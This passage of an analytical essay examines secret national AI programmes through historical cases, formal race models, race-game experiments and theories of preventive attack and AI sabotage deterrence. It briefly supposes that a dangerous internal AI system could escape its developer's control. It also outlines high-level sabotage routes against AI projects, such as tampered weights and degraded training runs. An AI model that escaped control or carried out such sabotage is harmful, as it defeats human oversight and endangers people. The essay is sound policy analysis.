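The United States gained politically from a secret lead in codebreaking at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922. It wanted Japan to accept six tons of large warships for every ten American tons, and Japan asked for seven. American codebreakers read a telegram from Tokyo telling the Japanese delegates that they could accept six if they had to. The American delegation held out and got six. Japan learned that its telegram had been read only in 1931, when the former head of the codebreaking office published a book about it.

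All four links held in that case. The codebreakers had access, and the delegation was small enough to receive their work quickly. The telegram bore directly on a decision Japan was about to make, so A could gain without threatening or damaging B. An AI system that reads B's messages during trade talks could work the same way. One that finds flaws in B's power stations would need many more steps to produce a political result.

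### What the atomic monopoly bought

The American atomic monopoly is the best-known test of what a temporary lead can achieve. Other governments knew about it, so it should have been much more useful for coercion than a hidden AI system would be.

The early results disappointed American officials. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded little, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next few years Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman then sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for almost a year.

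Part of the problem was integration. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, with few aircraft able to deliver them. That arsenal could not have destroyed the Soviet Union, and its size was so secret that even many American planners did not know it.

Historians disagree about how much the American nuclear monopoly achieved. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), Gar Alperovitz argued that American leaders used the bomb on Japan largely to gain leverage over Moscow, a claim many other historians dispute. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway found that the monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. In *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), Melvyn Leffler argued that it gave American officials the confidence to take risks such as rebuilding western Germany.

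Political scientists have a similar dispute about nuclear weapons in general. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that states with nuclear weapons are no better than others at forcing concessions, while Matthew Kroenig finds that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises.

Holloway's and Leffler's accounts are compatible, and both depend on Stalin knowing about the bomb. A secret AI lead could give A's officials the same confidence without giving B any reason for caution. A might then take a risk, expecting B to back down, but B might not, because it is unaware of the lead. A may also stay confident after the lead has ended. According to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior American officials did not want to believe that the monopoly was over after the Soviet test of 1949.

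The comparison is weaker for espionage. Governments have been very reluctant to use nuclear weapons since 1945, but they break into one another's networks every day. So the nuclear monopoly's poor record at forcing concessions is weak evidence of what A could gain by reading B's messages.

### Reading a benchmark gap

The size of a benchmark gap between two models depends heavily on the test, and the usual mistake is to treat that gap as a gap in power. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models AISI tested and includes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware.

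| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs (AISI) | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy (Irregular) | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium (Irregular) | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard (Irregular) | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (Irregular) | 0% | 0% |

A minister in State B should ask which row most resembles B's own systems, because the apparent gap between the models depends on the network they are tested on. A network slightly too hard for the older model but within reach of the newer one will always produce a dramatic result. From the first row alone, the minister would conclude that the older model was worthless and the newer one unstoppable, and from the last row alone, that nothing had changed.

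Suppose the answer is the Hard row. With the invented figures for the later links, A's chance of a political gain from one attempt rises from

$$0.17 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \approx 1.0\%$$

to about 2.3%. A could reply that attempts are cheap and that it will make hundreds. That would bring its chance of getting in somewhere close to certainty, and the overall figure towards 6%, but it would not go much higher by repetition alone. The same overworked analysts would have to read everything that A steals, and the same government in B would have to change its mind.

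## Predicting how rivals change their pace and their caution

State B can react to A's programme long before A achieves anything with it. If B suspects that A is ahead, it can speed up its own AI work, and the quickest way may be to spend less time on safety tests. Researchers who have built formal models of such races disagree about whether hidden capability makes a race more dangerous, mainly because they make different assumptions about what is hidden and from whom.

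### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

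A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large $\mu$ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They compared three conditions: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. For two teams with $\mu \geq 1+e$, the chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability is

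$$\frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2},$$

and when both know everything it is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{3e}+\frac{(\mu-e)^3}{3e\mu^2}.$$

With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, these come to 33% and 42%. The table adds two other cases. (Its last row needs a slightly different formula for private knowledge, because $\mu$ is smaller there.)

| $\mu$ | $e$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
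| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing more about a rival raises the risk in the first two rows. When capabilities are private, a strong team assumes it is probably ahead and can be careful. Only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams that see they are level will both neglect safety, because being slightly less careful could decide the race. If $\mu$ is large, two teams are level more often than they are both weak.

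In the last row, skill matters so little that nearly every team is weak enough to take risks, and private knowledge is the more dangerous condition. Having more competitors usually increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 23% in the second row rises to 45%.

For a covert programme, the last two columns are the ones to compare. While A's capability stays secret, B knows only its own. If B finds out what A has, and A knows as much about B, the final column applies. Secrecy cannot produce the conditions in the first column, because there A doesn't know its own capability either. The model also assumes that every team knows it is in a race. If B doesn't know that A is competing, B may not be racing at all, in which case none of the columns applies.

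### When luck can decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption. In the earlier model the highest score wins for certain, whereas here the weaker of two states sometimes gets lucky. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety level, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}.$$

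(Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) The number $m$, called decisiveness, determines how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if $m$ is 2, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. As $m$ grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013. Decisiveness affects only who finishes first, not how much the winner gains.

The change can reverse the result. In their main example, with $\mu = 1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when $m$ is above 6 and less dangerous when it is below. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, even against a rival it knows is level with it. Public knowledge then has mostly good effects, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

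The direction of this result is more useful than the number 6. For the same $\mu$ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both conditions, so secrecy makes almost no difference in this example without luck. Nobody has estimated $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology refines an existing one. That description would fit the steady gains from adding data and computing power better than it would fit a search for a new training method.

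The effect of a wide gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that, if rivals are only moderately adversarial, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. So if A revealed a large lead, a mildly hostile rival might become more cautious, but a very hostile one might take more risks.

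Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with past races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force could not check this and estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In this case secrecy sped up the race by hiding a weakness. But the United States kept building after 1961 and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the false estimate cannot explain the whole build-up.

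Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as an example of secrecy keeping a race from starting. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival responded with a programme of its own. Its neighbours could hardly have built a bomb anyway, so this is weak evidence that secrecy was the reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to show how the model works, so the cases do not test it.

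### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking developers could slow down without a government forcing them to. They think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

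Each developer chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed $g$ below 1. There is no danger while the leading developer's capability stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further ahead of the threshold.

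A developer's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's capability at a lower rate, $\beta$. When both advance at full speed, each developer's profit therefore grows at rate $\alpha - \beta$.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both developers always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, developers that are level with each other advance at speed $g$ along the threshold. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, waiting is not worthwhile and they race. A developer that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it draws level, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

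The comparison is easiest to follow if the hazard above the threshold is a constant, $\lambda$. Let $r$ be the rate at which developers discount later profits. For each unit of current profit, two level developers who start at the threshold can expect

$$\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda} \ \text{ from racing and } \ \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \ \text{ from pacing}.$$

Pacing is at least as good as racing if

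$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

If the hazard changes with distance, $\lambda$ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Fudenberg and Koh construct the pacing profile only when this condition holds.

One of their examples uses $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $r = 3$. If the effective hazard is 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium, because the condition requires a hazard of at least $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Pacing is then worth $1/2.5 = 0.40$, compared with $1/2.9 \approx 0.345$ for racing.

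Both developers would prefer to pace, but racing is an equilibrium too. A developer that expects its rival to race regardless would lose ground by slowing down and gain only a short period of safety. Racing stops being an equilibrium only if the effective hazard exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 1.0 here. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

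Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, provided that the developers recognise it. Two developers who wrongly believed that the hazard was 0.4 would race.

Secrecy could also affect $g$, which the model treats as fixed. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make cooperation on safety research much harder. Suppose that, without shared research, safety advances at 0.3 instead of 0.5. The hazard needed for pacing then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so rivals facing a constant hazard of 0.6, who could have held back before, would now race.

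### When a rival cannot see the latest progress

So far, each developer has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer keeps a new model internal for a time $L$ before deploying it, and that its rival can't see the model's capability until then. A developer that stops pacing can therefore race for time $L$ before its rival responds. This gives it a lead of $(1-g)L$, which it keeps even if both race from then on.

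With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula for the value of racing in secret becomes

$$B(L) = \frac{1-e^{-2.4L}}{2.4}+\frac{e^{-2.4L}}{2.9}.$$

The first term is the profit the cheat earns before its rival finds out, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Pacing is worth 0.40, while secret racing is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 and 0.410 if it is 1. The longest lag at which both developers prefer to pace is about 0.61. One unit of lag is the time a racing developer takes to gain one unit of capability, so these lags do not translate into months. If the hazard is 0.55 instead of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag falls to about 0.04.

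The lag affects whether pacing can last only when the effective hazard is at least 0.5 but below 1.0. Below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is, and at 1.0 or above, it can last however long the lag is. But joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even with a hazard above 1.0. Secrecy alone doesn't explain this result, which is partly due to Fudenberg and Koh using a less demanding definition of equilibrium in this part of the paper.

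If State A never deploys its system openly, the lag is endless and racing in secret is worth $1/2.4 \approx 0.417$, which is more than pacing is worth. Racing in secret is also worth more than pacing at any constant hazard below $(1-g)\alpha$. If B thinks that A could hide a programme indefinitely, B can rely on A's restraint only if the danger is great enough to restrain A even when it is unobserved.

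Two of the model's assumptions fit a covert programme badly. The model assumes that a system earns nothing until its developer deploys it, but an intelligence agency can use one in secret from the first day. A's temptation to cheat should therefore be stronger than calculated. The model also assumes that internal systems are harmless, but a dangerous one could escape its developer's control before any release.

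In an earlier paper from July, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine the opposite problem, in which a developer stops and its rival takes time to notice. Stopping is permanent in their model. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. A developer with this position needs to see that the others have stopped.

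If two rivals learn too slowly that the other has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. No such equilibrium exists if each sees everything the other does immediately and the danger of going further eventually outweighs the profit. A state that hides its programme also hides any decision to pause it, so its rival may keep racing against a project that has stopped.

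Faster detection does not always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers who each suspect that their rival will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, faster detection can at first make early stopping impossible, because each developer prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

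### Why the models disagree

| Model | What stays hidden | From whom | Effect of secrecy on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | All capabilities | Everyone, including their owners | Lowers it |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's capability | Its rivals | Lowers it if enmity is high and skill matters, but can raise it otherwise |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each state's capability | Its rival | Can lower it if a small lead settles the race, raises it if luck matters more |
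| Fudenberg and Koh (September) | A recent burst of speed | The rival, until deployment | Raises it at moderate hazards by making restraint harder |
| Fudenberg and Koh (July) | A decision to stop | The rival, until news arrives | Raises it if news is slow, with mixed effects at intermediate trust |

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. assume a race and study how careful the competitors will be, while Fudenberg and Koh study whether the competitors have to race at all. Secrecy can affect both in the same rivalry. If A hides its system, B may not learn that the two are level and so may not cut corners this year, but the secrecy may also make it harder for either to trust the other's restraint next year.

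In the earlier example, B discovers A's system in month 3. B's response should depend on what it believed before. If B was already racing and learns that A is only just ahead, it has the strongest reason to skip safety work. If it learns that A is far ahead, it may ease off, unless it thinks a victory for A would be a catastrophe. If B was holding back because it thought A was too, it will probably stop doing so.

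A single finding from these papers, such as the 2013 result that information increases danger, is therefore a poor guide to B's behaviour. An assessor needs evidence of what B believes, which is harder to get than evidence of A's capabilities.

### Could self-interest favour a pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models two states that must choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe brings a loss of $C$, which can be greater than 1. A state that loses the race but avoids catastrophe gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage.

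For two equally capable states with $W = 1$ and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the formulas predict that both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

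Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. If instead the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds become about 0.8 and 5.9.

The result is different when one state is well ahead. With a capability gap of 0.2 and low uncertainty, the leader pauses and the laggard races when costs are between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is likely to win anyway and has more reason to be safe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. A government that paused in this situation would particularly want to know whether its weaker rival had a hidden programme.

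In the model, each state knows the size of the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would favour a moratorium, but they did not model that uncertainty. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, open letters and international summits. This evidence shows growing public concern, but not how bad a cabinet would consider a catastrophe to be if it thought its rival was six months from superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

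*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a philosophical argument that starts from the prisoner's dilemma supporters of racing describe, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The paper lowers the payoff of a mutual race because such a race raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, from misaligned AI to nuclear war. It also lowers the payoff of racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, for instance if a rival steals its model.

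| A's payoff | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 3 (was 4) | 1 (was 2) |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because if B holds back, A gets 3 whether it races or not. But if B races, A still gets 1 more by racing too, so on these numbers alone A should race if there is any chance that B will.

The argument therefore depends on their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose B races with probability $q_0$ if A holds back and $q_1$ if A races. Holding back is better for A when

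$$3(1-q_0) > 3(1-q_1)+q_1,$$

which simplifies to $q_1 > 1.5\,q_0$. If B would race with a probability of 40% in response to restraint, A should hold back only if its own racing would push that above 60%. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the payoffs only as a ranking, so the factor of 1.5 is an illustration.)

Secrecy weakens this part of the case. If A races without B noticing, B has no new reason to race, $q_1$ stays close to $q_0$, and A appears to gain by cheating. But the risk of catastrophe remains, and B may still find out and conclude that A was never going to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing encourages secrecy, because each side wants to stop the other from copying its ideas. The public then finds it harder to scrutinise the risks.

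Rendall and colleagues make the same point about secrecy, but they include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so this is not independent support. Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors.

### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can at least test whether people behave as the models assume. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units.

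A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers then explored what else might explain the 338 participants' choices, the clearest influence was the opponent's last move. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

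The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

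If falling behind does make people less careful, that would not necessarily contradict the idea that a laggard who sees a wide gap will ease off, because gaps in the game were usually small enough to close in a few rounds. The experiment does not test secrecy, since both players saw each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress throughout.

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with people from the earlier experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on the study. The comparison used 60 sequences of play from each model and 340 from people.

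| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as people's, but there are large differences that the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence and 93% of those from Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two. People responded mainly to the opponent's last move, whereas GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk.

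It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. In a separate test, replacing Safe and Unsafe with P and Q changed how a model played, depending on which letter meant Safe.

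None of this evidence comes from observing governments compete in AI. The formal models depend on quantities such as enmity, decisiveness and the harm a catastrophe would do, which nobody has measured for Washington or Beijing. The volunteers risked only their own winnings, while a real disaster would also harm people who had no say in the race. They also decided alone, whereas a government's choices emerge from arguments among ministries, companies and parties facing elections.

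Language models are an even less reliable substitute. If an analyst in State B asks one to play A's government, the answer may depend mostly on which company made the model.

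## Judging the danger of sabotage or war

State B can try to stop A's programme instead of racing or holding back. It could bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, hack the data centre's cooling system or bomb the building. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger and takes place before the rival threatens to strike. Political scientists have studied such attacks mostly with nuclear weapons in mind, but much of their reasoning applies to secret AI programmes.

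### Why A cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this problem leads to war when the shift in power is large and rapid.

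A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that A and B divide something worth 1 a year, for this year and the next ten. If they fought today, each would have a 50% chance of winning all of it, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting today is therefore worth

$$11 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 4.4$$

to B. Next year A's AI system will be ready, and B's chance of winning a war will fall to 20%. A will then have no reason to give B more than B could get by fighting, which is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ a year. Even if A hands over everything this year, waiting is worth only

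$$1 + 10 \times 0.16 = 2.6,$$

so B attacks now. An equal split for all 11 years would give each side 5.5, which both would prefer to war, but B knows that A could break the deal as soon as its system worked. A smaller shift would be less dangerous. If B's chance of winning fell only to 45%, waiting would be worth up to 4.6, and A could buy peace with concessions this year.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. A can't offer to limit a programme it denies having, and if A says it has stopped, B can't check. B also has to guess how far its chances will fall. In the example, B should attack if they will fall below 42.5%, but nobody outside A's programme could estimate the military effect of an untested AI system that precisely.

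### Attacking on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out that most large, fast shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision, peace should last, because a state will not start a programme that its rival would attack. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result once the rival can no longer stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and may then find that its target had no such programme.

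Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Western intelligence had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, so American officials were not reassured when inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no sign that Iraq had revived it. They also expected a quick and fairly cheap war. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

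Other scholars doubt that suspicion caused the war. According to the minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002, the head of MI6 reported from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". If he was right, the uncertainty about Iraq's weapons was mainly a justification. Ahsan Butt argues that the United States invaded mainly to demonstrate its power after the attacks of September 2001. David Lake, writing before *Known Unknowns* appeared, objected that theories of rational bargaining neglect domestic politics and misjudgement, such as failing to foresee what an occupation would cost.

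The Iraq War is a single case, and Debs and Monteiro chose it because it illustrates their argument. Iraq also could not retaliate against American cities. States have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. An attack on a leading AI programme in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power.

### State B's attack calculation

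B can compare what an attack would save with what it would cost. Let $b$ be B's belief that A has a dangerous programme, $L$ the loss to B if that programme succeeds, $e$ the chance that an attack would prevent this, and $c$ the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Losses and costs are on a scale where 1 is the loss of everything B's government values. B should attack if

$$b \times L \times e > c.$$

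Suppose that B gives A's programme a 30% probability, expects a loss of 0.2 if it succeeds, and thinks an attack would work 60% of the time. The attack would save $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ and cost 0.1, so B holds back. If B is instead 90% sure of the programme and expects a loss of 0.4, the attack would save $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.216$, and B attacks. (All these numbers are invented.)

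The table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the decision.

| Estimate | When B holds back | B would attack if it were | When B attacks | B would hold back if it were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the programme | 0.3 | above 0.83 | 0.9 | below 0.42 |
| Loss if it succeeds | 0.2 | above 0.56 | 0.4 | below 0.19 |
| Chance that an attack works | 0.6 | no value is enough | 0.6 | below 0.28 |
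| Cost of attacking | 0.1 | below 0.036 | 0.1 | above 0.216 |

The cautious B would not attack because of a small error in a single estimate, but it would after two moderate errors in the same direction, because a belief of 0.5 and a loss of 0.35 give 0.105. Such errors are likely to occur together. For example, an analyst who sees an intelligence agency buying chips to run commercial models, and wrongly concludes that it is training its own frontier model, will overestimate both the probability of a secret programme and what it could do.

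B may also overestimate how well an attack would work. If there is an even chance that A has a second site that B hasn't found, and an attack on the first site alone would achieve nothing, the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The attack would then save 0.108, barely more than B would lose by attacking. Bombing a data centre after training has finished may destroy the chips but leave A with copies of the model. An attack can also make the target more determined. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq began secret enrichment work the following year.

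An assessor should expect sabotage on suspicions far too weak to start a war. Suppose that a covert cyberattack would reduce B's payoff by only 0.02 but work only 30% of the time. With a loss of 0.2, B should launch the attack once B's belief exceeds 0.33, whereas it would need a belief of 0.83 to justify bombing.

The same numbers illustrate another of Debs and Monteiro's results, that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit states that are not arming. With a loss of 0.4, B attacks once it puts the probability that A has a secret programme above 0.42. If A built often enough to keep B above that threshold after an unsuccessful search, B would always attack and A would gain nothing by building. If A built less often, B would never attack and A could build safely. In equilibrium, A builds just often enough to leave B at 0.42 after an unsuccessful search, so 58% of B's attacks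 without proof hit a state that has built nothing. If B's attacks worked 90% of the time instead of 60%, the threshold would fall to 0.28, and 72% of these attacks would be mistakes.

### When leaders might choose a preventive attack

The most direct study of this danger is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), by two researchers at RAND, an American research institute. They examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same judgement.

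*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the four variables that RAND considers most important. Three correspond to the expected shift in power ($L$), the effectiveness of an attack ($e$) and its cost ($c$). The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This matters because B loses much less from a rival becoming stronger if B does not expect the rival to use its strength. The list does not include B's doubt about whether a programme exists, so an assessor has to add that when the programme is covert.

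According to the passages Clark quotes, sabotage or war is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Clark concludes that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

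The finding about monopolies fits the commitment problem. A state that has AGI and sees a rival catching up is about to lose relative power, and it may have better means of attack than it will ever have again. So A could become the attacker when its secret lead is about to end. An assessor who considers only whether B will strike A's data centres would miss this risk.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Iraq is an example of the first effect. The second may be more common, but a decision not to start a war leaves much less evidence.

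### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing these dangers would use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

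*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state seeking dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of its system. According to the paper, rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and a state that understands this will not try. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and claims that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The argument depends on three premises.

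The danger of sabotage or war depends partly on whether rivals notice the project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to be enough to detect it. They write that at most companies, a spy would need only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. They also expect satellites to easily find a Manhattan Project-style compound in the desert.

Sabotage must also be easy. Insiders could tamper with a model's weights or training data, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run or attack the cooling and power systems. If that failed, a state could threaten or carry out missile strikes. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, yet hackers and insiders could still get at it.

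Both sides must understand which actions will provoke which response. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that runs from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider war. Each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

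Critics have attacked all three premises. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that AI progress is much harder to see than a nuclear attack, and that sabotage might only delay a project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. A central problem is the choice of red line, because rivals who wait until AI has fully automated AI research may have too little time to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to basing the control of AI on threats of preventive war, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

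Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge of a rival's project or perfectly defined red lines, and that governments can clarify the lines by talking to each other. This is a reasonable answer for large projects, since nuclear deterrence also survived a lot of ambiguity, but it is less convincing for secret ones, because governments can't discuss the limits of a project that one of them denies having.

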